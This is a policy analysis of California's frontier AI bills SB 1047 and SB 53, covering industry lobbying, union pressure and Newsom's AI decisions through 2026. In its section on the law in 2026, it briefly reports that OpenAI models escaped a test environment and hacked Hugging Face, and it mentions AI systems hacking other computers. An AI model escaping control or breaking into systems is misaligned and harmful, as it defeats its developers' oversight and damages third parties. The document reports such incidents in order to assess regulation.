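The committee's September 11 list has nine opponents of SB 53. Five opposed the bill outright, including the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association. The other four, the three business groups and the Insights Association, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. By the Public Press's count, 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition to SB 1047 in 2024. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the nine come from a single committee's list, but differences in counting can't explain so large a gap.

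Opponents also criticized SB 53 less publicly than they had SB 1047. Transformer reported that companies mostly took their complaints to Wiener's office instead of publishing them. They now raised concerns about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, whereas in 2024 they had warned that SB 1047 would ruin startups and send developers to jail.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the last amendments, and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its letter to the committee, the company welcomed disclosure rules in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic said the requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did. This argument was commercial as well as public-spirited, because a company that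 spends heavily on safety tests benefits from a law that stops its competitors from saving money by dropping theirs.

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, an August 11 letter to Newsom, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Lehane didn't name SB 53, and OpenAI didn't ask for a veto. OpenAI had already signed a federal agreement and announced that it would sign the European code, so it would have met California's requirements without doing anything more. Lehane argued correctly that federal agencies can run tests that need classified knowledge, which a state can't match. But the European code doesn't require companies to publish their safety frameworks in full,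 so under Lehane's plan Californians would have lost the public disclosure that was the bill's main purpose.

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage called OpenAI's position "very disingenuous" because the company had never said what federal regulation it wanted. Newsom and Wiener granted a small part of OpenAI's request. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

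Google took no public position on the bill. Meta waited until Newsom had signed it before calling it "a positive step" (KQED, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*). CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of the large developers, asked Newsom to veto it. A company can stay on good terms with a governor by letting its trade association object, so the large developers may have been less content with the bill than their silence suggests.

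Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, added a constitutional argument on September 2 in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have concluded that this also limits what states can do when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under a test from a 1970 Supreme Court case, a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

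Perault and Ramaswamy argued that some state AI laws might fail this test. A developer can't easily write a safety plan for only one state, or keep a freely downloadable model out of that state. Small companies also can't recover the cost of complying from customers if their product is free. Their examples were AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, and New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill similar to SB 53. They didn't mention SB 53, but lawyers later discussed it in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*.

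The firm's argument is weaker against SB 53 than against its own examples. The revenue test exempts small companies from most duties, and a company with over $500 million a year in revenue can afford to write a safety framework. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, despite its costs for farmers elsewhere. The firm's remaining point is that California is in effect setting a national rule, because a published framework covers a company's models everywhere, but Newsom considered that an advantage.

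Meanwhile, the industry was preparing to spend on elections. In August Meta launched a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future. Both aimed to discourage AI regulation in general. They were a clearer threat to legislators seeking reelection than to Newsom, who couldn't run for governor again. But as a possible presidential candidate, he would have noticed them too.

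### Newsom's reasons and the rival explanations

Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, gave two main reasons for signing. First, SB 53 built on the working group's "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI without stifling innovation. Second, Congress had set no national standards, so California could offer other governments a blueprint. He wrote that if Congress later passed standards at least as protective, the legislature should align the state's rules with them. Much of the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) is about the state's AI industry, including the statement that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California.

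Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 has the same gap, but he didn't return to the objection in his message. The business groups told the committee that SB 53 missed small but dangerous models, citing both DeepSeek and the governor's own experts. If this was Newsom's chief worry in 2024, he had good reason to veto SB 53 as well. A defender could answer that the Department of Technology will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but SB 1047 would also have let regulators change its computing threshold.

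Of the differences between the bills, SB 53's lighter requirements best explain Newsom's change of mind. SB 1047 carried much larger penalties and could have stopped a company from releasing a model, which SB 53 cannot do. Wiener himself described SB 53 to the September 11 hearing as "very light touch". Before the decision, Jim Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, predicted that Newsom's need for money from the technology industry would be decisive. The signature doesn't refute this, because the law burdens the industry so little.

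The working group's report made signing easier, but Newsom didn't require the bill to follow it. He accepted a text without the audits and with the kind of company-size test the group had advised against. The July version was closer to the report, but it is unknown whether he would have signed it. The report's value was more political. Li had opposed SB 1047, but she and her two colleagues publicly welcomed SB 53, saying it "moves us towards" their principles, so Newsom could approve a frontier AI law without appearing to reverse himself.

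The industry was also divided over SB 53, which helped, but mostly because the bill was narrower. Anthropic had already said in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. Unlike in 2024, OpenAI and Meta stopped short of public opposition to SB 53, which gave them much less to fear.

The lack of a federal law can't explain the change by itself, because Congress hadn't acted in 2024 either. The Senate's 99–1 vote at least made a state law more likely to survive.

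Lima-Strong thought SB 53 had drawn a broader range of supporters than SB 1047, including consumer advocates and some technology companies. More than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom that similar rules for early social media would have protected children. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 despite favorable polls and support from unions and film stars.

The most direct evidence about Newsom's decision is his administration's involvement in refining SB 53. In 2024 Wiener complained that he hadn't heard the governor's criticisms of SB 1047 while he could still amend it. In 2025 he thanked Newsom's administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". Governors don't often veto bills their own staff helped negotiate. By the week before the signing, Newsom was publicly hinting at his support, according to The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules*.

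Some of the last concessions may have been unnecessary. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had recently left his job as a White House AI adviser, told Transformer that he was about 75% confident SB 53 would become law by the end of September. He said this after the August 29 amendments but before the September 5 changes and Anthropic's endorsement. One forecast is weak evidence, but it suggests that well-informed people already expected Newsom to sign a version that still required companies to report stolen model weights.

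### The law in 2026

When Newsom signed SB 53, the Public Press counted five Bay Area companies the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The first serious test of its incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

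The law's definitions make that answer understandable. A critical safety incident usually requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and a break-in at a software company normally causes none of these. The one exception is for models that deceive their developers, and state officials evidently didn't think the escape fit it.

Still, the result is strange, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer, and an escape that hurts nobody is the kind of early warning the state would want. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It required a report when an incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and a spokesperson for the bill's author said this could include events that hadn't yet harmed anyone. The Hugging Face hack would have been much more likely to qualify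 under that wording.

Wiener said afterward that Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and settling for a narrower law, as Pho reported.

OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, when it said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A year earlier, it had asked Newsom to let companies in its position comply through other agreements. The 2026 request came a month after the hack, when OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing responsible, but it also weakens the claim that stricter reporting would be unworkable.

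On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian system of standards.

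The two laws only partly restore what SB 53 lost. The provisions Xinhua describes regulate auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are now compulsory. If the audit requirement in the July 2025 bill had survived, the register would have been ready a year before the first audits. The legislature could still add such a requirement to SB 53. Newsom's office called the new laws the first of their kind in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law on independent AI verification, after Connecticut and Virginia.

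The federal standards that Newsom asked for in his signing message were still not in place by late September 2026. WilmerHale reported that the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump late that month and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation over government oversight.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Cuéllar and 11 others, is the fullest assessment of SB 53 so far. The report calls the law a "critical first step" whose main value is the evidence it produces for later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It also says that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Another gap it identifies is the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and improve very quickly. Cuéllar helped design the approach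 the report assesses and has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates, so the report has the benefit of inside knowledge but also calls for some caution.

Official figures will take longer, because the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to give the legislature its first anonymized summary of incident reports until January 1, 2027. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports and the Department of Technology's first advice on the law's definitions are due the same day.

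## How much did union endorsement count?

Union endorsement probably made little difference to the fate of SB 1047 or SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which SAG-AFTRA's famous members campaigned for, and signed SB 53, which unions did very little publicly to support. His decisions on AI bills in 2024 and 2025 matched how hard industry was still fighting them at the end much more closely than how much effort unions had put in.

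The pattern weakened in 2026. National labor leaders told Newsom that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president, and by the end of September he had signed seven of the nine AI bills on their list. The state's main business lobby had opposed at least two of the seven.

### What influence would look like

A union could help a bill by winning legislators' votes, persuading the governor, changing the bill's text, or showing that support extended beyond the AI safety movement, and each kind of help would leave different evidence.

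There is no clear case of a member changing sides after a union got involved or citing a union to explain a vote, which would be the clearest evidence of influence. SB 1047 cleared its first Senate committee 9–0 when the Iron Workers were the only union on its list of supporters, and SB 53 passed both of its Senate policy committees without a "no" vote or a registered union supporter. The 2024 Assembly vote was closer. SB 1047 received 48 votes and needed 41, so union support was decisive only if it brought in at least eight members. A union as large as SEIU could do that, but its known work on the bill was a registered position and two brief appearances.

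The final Senate votes also suggest that union effort changed little. The Senate approved SB 1047 by 30–9 and SB 53 by 29–8. In August 2026 it approved SB 947, a workplace bill the Labor Federation had made a priority, by 29–10, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). Unions worked far harder for SB 947 than for the other two, but the votes were almost the same, probably because Democrats held a large majority in the Senate.

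Evidence of union influence on Newsom might have been a change in his position after he heard from unions, or a statement from his office that their support mattered. SAG-AFTRA claimed this kind of influence over the two digital replica bills, which he signed, but he vetoed SB 1047 despite the union's support. Newsom said SB 1047 had "created its own weather system" of interest, the Los Angeles Times reported, so the union's letter was one of many appeals. When he explained his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53, he wrote about risk, innovation and the lack of federal rules, not unions.

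The best evidence of union influence is in the text of SB 53, which gives labor three seats on the body planning CalCompute, though nobody has shown that a union asked for them. The bill's whistleblower section leaves out contractors, so unions either didn't try to keep them in or tried and failed.

Unions may still have helped by making the coalition look broader. SAG-AFTRA's letter brought SB 1047 press coverage that an AI safety group would have struggled to get, and it gave legislators a reason to think the bill's supporters were not all from one movement. But the next year, SB 53's promoters put forward researchers and company founders and hardly mentioned unions. If union support had been very valuable in this way, the sponsors would presumably have wanted more of it.

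### SB 7, the bill unions cared about more

Newsom and organized labor were already at odds over technology before 2025. In 2024 the legislature shelved a bill to make Google and Meta pay news outlets for their content. Newsom helped negotiate a replacement, under which Google and the state would spend $250 million over five years on AI research and local journalism. The unions that represent journalists were not part of the talks and opposed the deal. Lorena Gonzalez of the Labor Federation then said publicly that the governor was "enamored" with tech, according to the Los Angeles Times. Newsom also vetoed two Teamsters bills on driverless trucks.

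SB 7, which the Labor Federation sponsored, tested the relationship most. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it the "No Robo Bosses Act". It dealt with automated decision systems, software that scores workers or makes recommendations about them, such as whom to discipline or fire. Employers would have had to tell workers before using such software, and could not have relied mainly on customer ratings when making decisions with it.

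Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. He agreed that these systems could sometimes harm workers. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for "even the most innocuous tools", and thought customer ratings could help employers reward good staff, according to the veto message quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). He had made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

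The California Chamber of Commerce said it was grateful that the governor had "heard the concerns of a broad, diverse coalition" (CalChamber, 2025). This is a lobby's account of its own success, but the veto message did repeat one of the coalition's standard complaints, that the bill covered harmless software.

The legislature passed SB 7 and SB 53 in the same month, and Newsom decided them within two weeks of each other. Unions had proposed SB 7 and cared about it a great deal, but they did little for SB 53 in public. Newsom vetoed SB 7 and signed SB 53, which suggests that union commitment was not the main influence on his decisions.

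### The warning about 2028

On February 4, 2026, labor leaders held a press conference near the Capitol and tied the issue to Newsom's widely expected run for president in 2028. Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, attended with Gonzalez and the heads of five state federations. The five states included Iowa, traditionally an early state in the presidential primaries, and Georgia and North Carolina, which wanted earlier places in the calendar. Gonzalez said union members would not have "a lot of motivation to walk precincts" for a candidate who ignored what was taking away their jobs, CalMatters reported. Charlie Wishman of the Iowa federation said Newsom should expect questions about AI from union members before the state's caucuses.

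This was a much more direct threat than anything unions said in public about SB 1047. In its 2024 letter, SAG-AFTRA mentioned no consequence for a veto. The artists who reminded Newsom of their votes came closer to a threat, but his next election was years away. In 2026 the federations were talking about volunteers in particular states he would need to win.

The companies had leverage too. Meta spent $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, its highest total yet, and had just put $65 million into political committees that support pro-AI candidates. California also faced a projected $18 billion budget deficit and relied increasingly on tax revenue from AI.

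Gonzalez announced that the Federation would sponsor or support two dozen AI bills that year. On May 21 Newsom signed an executive order to prepare workers and businesses for disruption from AI. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) later presented the order as the foundation for the September laws. The order let Newsom show concern about jobs before he had to decide on any of labor's bills. It evidently didn't satisfy the unions, since Shuler wrote to him in September asking for all nine bills on labor's list, which she called "a floor to protect workers".

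### What labor won and lost on September 30

On September 30, his last day to act on the year's bills, Newsom signed SB 947, the new version of SB 7. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists it as Chapter 859 of that year's statutes, with rules that take effect on July 1, 2027. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026), no other state bans employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people.

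Suppose a delivery company has cameras in its vans, and the software recommends firing a driver for unsafe driving. Under SB 947, if the company relies mainly on the software, a person has to corroborate the result with other relevant information, because the software may have flagged the driver when another car cut in. The company must also tell the driver in writing how it used the software and, on request, describe the driver's data it used in the decision. The penalty for a violation is $500.

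The same day, Newsom signed three other bills that the Federation had sponsored alone or with the Teamsters. SB 951 requires employers to include information about AI in the notices they already give before mass layoffs, if AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses. AB 1883 restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems. AB 1331 bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms. He also signed AB 1979, a California Nurses Association bill that keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions.

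Seven of labor's nine bills became law, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. They were apparently SB 903, against replacing mental health workers with AI, and AB 2575, to protect health workers who refuse to follow an AI recommendation. An earlier version of the article, Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), lists both as bills Newsom had left out of his signing announcement and still had to decide on by the end of the day.

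Labor also lost much of SB 947 before it reached the governor. In response to the SB 7 veto, McNerney had left out the notice before use and the limit on customer ratings from the start. Later amendments removed workers' rights to appeal a decision and to sue, along with independent contractors and the word "deactivation", the term app companies use for cutting off a driver. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's registered opponents in June, though that doesn't prove they obtained the change. The Federation sponsored SB 947 but could not prevent these cuts. Gonzalez said it "should be a stronger bill" but defended its main principle. A year earlier, late amendments had similarly removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections.

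### The bills compared

In the table, "supported" means that unions registered positions or wrote letters but did not sponsor the bill.

| Bill and year | Union commitment | Industry's last known position | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 and AB 1836, digital replicas, 2024 | SAG-AFTRA sponsored and helped draft them | Film studios neutral after initial opposition | Signed |
| SB 1047, frontier AI, 2024 | Supported; SAG-AFTRA letter and celebrity campaign | Most large developers, investors and trade groups opposed; Anthropic leaned in favor | Vetoed |
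| SB 53, frontier AI, 2025 | Supported, with little public effort | Trade groups opposed; Anthropic in favor; other large developers avoided open opposition | Signed |
| SB 7, automated management, 2025 | Labor Federation sponsored | Broad business coalition opposed | Vetoed |
| SB 947, automated management, 2026 | Federation and Teamsters sponsored; presidential warning | CalChamber opposed | Signed |
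| SB 951, notice of AI layoffs, 2026 | Federation sponsored; presidential warning | CalChamber opposed | Signed |
| AB 1331 and AB 1883, surveillance, 2026 | Federation and Teamsters sponsored; presidential warning | Unclear | Signed |
| AB 1979, clinical decisions, 2026 | Nurses' union sponsored; on labor's list | CalChamber neutral after amendments | Signed |
| AB 2575, health workers, 2026 | On labor's list | CalChamber opposed in July | Apparently vetoed |
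| SB 903, mental health workers, 2026 | On labor's list | Unclear | Apparently vetoed |

In every row for 2024 and 2025, Newsom signed the bills if the affected companies were neutral or divided and vetoed them if most were still opposed (last two columns). The strength of union backing did not predict his decisions. He signed one pair of bills that a union had sponsored but vetoed another union-sponsored bill. Of the two bills that unions supported without sponsoring, he signed one and vetoed the other.

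The 2026 bills fit this pattern less well. CalChamber opposed both SB 947 and SB 951, citing compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Newsom signed them anyway. In June 2026 the privacy committee listed more than 50 opponents of SB 947, including TechNet, Uber and associations of hospitals, grocers and counties, compared with nine opponents of SB 53 in September 2025.

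AB 1776, an antitrust bill that labor supported, is another awkward case. In July, CalChamber (2026) called it the largest expansion of antitrust law "in world history", and Newsom signed it in September (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026).

By the time SB 947 reached Newsom, it no longer covered gig workers or allowed private lawsuits. Those amendments may have weakened the opposition, even if CalChamber never changed its formal position, which would reconcile Newsom's signature with the industry explanation. But if the signature is the only evidence that opposition was weak, the argument is circular, because no signature could ever count against the explanation.

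The kind of opponent may matter more than the number of opponents. Newsom's main worry in 2024 was that California would lose its lead in AI, and a company that trains models can at least threaten to train them elsewhere. A supermarket or a hospital can't move its workers to Texas to avoid a rule about firing them. This would help explain why he could sign SB 947 despite its long list of opponents, but not why he vetoed SB 7, which many of the same kinds of employers opposed.

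Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and SB 7, then about a year after each veto signed a narrower successor, SB 53 and SB 947 respectively, from which each bill's author had removed much of what opponents disliked. The unions did little for SB 53 and a great deal for SB 947, so union pressure wasn't necessary for a narrower bill to be signed. The driverless truck bill seems consistent with this pattern, even though Newsom vetoed it twice. He said in his second veto message that he had offered amendments and its supporters had not accepted them.

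The business coalition disputed that SB 947 was a concession. In June it told the committee that the bill undid many amendments made to SB 7 and was a "step backwards". The committee's staff thought it "significantly narrower". Both were partly right at that stage. McNerney had removed the notices that Newsom complained about, but had added a ban on using a software result that nobody could corroborate and had explicitly included the state's public universities. After later cuts, the staff's description is much easier to accept for the bill Newsom signed.

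### Why the comparison proves little

Eleven or twelve bills are too few to separate the effects of causes that tend to occur together, and these bills differ in almost every other way. Some affect film studios, some AI developers and some nearly every employer in the state. Newsom decided all of them, so the pattern may not hold for other governors.

The larger problem is that companies' opposition depends on what a bill requires. The studios dropped their opposition to the replica bills, and developers were quieter about SB 53, partly because these bills required little of them. Newsom may have signed the bills because they were moderate. If so, he and the companies were reacting to the same contents and neither caused the other's decision, but the table would look the same as if the companies had influenced him.

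The table also leaves out every bill that died before reaching Newsom, and business lobbying often succeeds at that earlier stage. CalChamber labeled 31 bills "cost drivers" in 2026. By July, according to CalChamber, only seven remained targets, because the others had died or changed enough to lose the label. A bill on workplace surveillance had failed in the legislature the previous autumn. Counting only the bills that reached the governor therefore makes business opposition seem weaker than it was. It may also make unions seem weaker, because a threat from a large union can keep a bill it opposes from ever getting a vote.

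### What research on lobbying suggests

Political scientists have tried to avoid these problems by studying many more cases. The best-known attempt is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues. They interviewed more than 300 people and followed a random sample of 98 Washington lobbying issues from 1999 through 2002. Policy had not changed on roughly 60 percent of the issues by the end. The money and staff on each side were only weakly related to who won.

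Resources can still matter. Baumgartner and colleagues argued that existing policy reflects past contests, so richer groups have often won before a study begins. Each side of a dispute also tends to include both wealthy and poor organizations. On SB 53, unions and small nonprofits were on the same side as Anthropic. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that active allies among senior officials help more than money, which fits SB 53 because the governor's administration worked on the text.

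Amy McKay's *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012) used interviews with 776 lobbyists and records of what happened to 77 federal proposals to estimate that it took about 3.5 lobbyists working for a proposal to offset one working against it. If something similar holds in Sacramento, a union's support would count for less than a company's opposition even when both lobbied equally hard. The likely reason is that a bill has to get through every committee, both floors and the governor, and opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages.

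Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the influence of business groups and mass-membership groups, including unions, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They examined 1,779 questions about proposed federal policies between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy. In their model, the positions of business groups had an estimated effect of 0.43, nearly twice the 0.24 for mass-membership groups. They measured which groups favored or opposed a policy but not how hard each one worked, so their study can't show whether a union gains more by threatening a politician than by writing a letter.

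All three studies concern Washington, where passing any law is difficult. California's legislature passed dozens of AI bills in 2024 alone, and unions are stronger there than in most states. Opponents may have less of an advantage in Sacramento, at least until a bill reaches a governor who worries about the technology industry.

### Did the threat work better than the letters?

SB 7 and SB 947 are the closest thing to a controlled test of electoral pressure. They had the same author, the same main sponsor and much of the same language, and they reached Newsom a year apart. He vetoed SB 7, labor then made an explicit threat about the presidential campaign, and he later signed SB 947.

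Other things changed too. The bill became much narrower. The public may also have become more worried, since a Pew poll in August 2026 found that job loss was Americans' most important reason for concern about AI, and news of AI systems hacking into other computers had kept AI in the headlines. Newsom also had a new reason to draw a contrast with President Trump, who had welcomed technology executives to the White House the day before the signing and praised self-regulation. Along with labor's bills, Newsom signed a mocking executive order saying California would keep calling artificial intelligence "artificial intelligence", after the Trump administration had adopted the term "super intelligence".

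The participants' explanations don't help much, because most of them credit their own side. "When working people organize, we get results," Gonzalez said after the signing. Shuler said the bills had passed despite "a massive corporate lobbying campaign". Newsom's statement was about putting people at the center as technology changes work. Like any politician, he didn't present his decision as a response to pressure.

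Todd O'Boyle of the trade group Chamber of Progress told the Los Angeles Times in 2024 that Newsom was not too close to the industry but was "very mindful" of the jobs and tax revenue it provides. CalMatters reported that in February 2026 Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, told students that in Newsom's place she would worry about being blamed for a recession, especially with a federal campaign ahead. By this reasoning, Newsom's ambition made him more cautious about regulating AI. The unions' campaign tried to make opposing regulation a risk to that ambition too.

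Union endorsement did not guarantee Newsom's signature. Less than two weeks before he signed the AI bills, he vetoed AB 1383, which would have improved pensions for public employees and let police and firefighters retire at 55 instead of 57. A large group of public employee unions had sponsored the bill, and the legislature had approved it almost unanimously. Newsom said it would cost too much. In *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes*, Walters (2026) saw the veto as part of a habit of steering between left and right. If Newsom had only wanted labor's support for 2028, he would have had an obvious reason to sign the pension bill. The AI bills were cheaper for the state, and national labor leaders had publicly said they would judge him on those bills.

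The threat probably helped, mostly by making Newsom want a version of these bills that he could sign. The amendments determined what that version contained. There is less evidence that SAG-AFTRA's letter on SB 1047 helped, and Newsom could ignore it without consequence. Unions never made a comparable threat over a frontier safety bill, so it is unknown whether one would have saved SB 1047, whose opponents could tell Newsom that the state's most valuable industry was at stake.

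When asked after the signing whether Newsom had earned the AFL-CIO's endorsement, its spokesperson Steve Smith told Johnson that it was too soon to discuss one.
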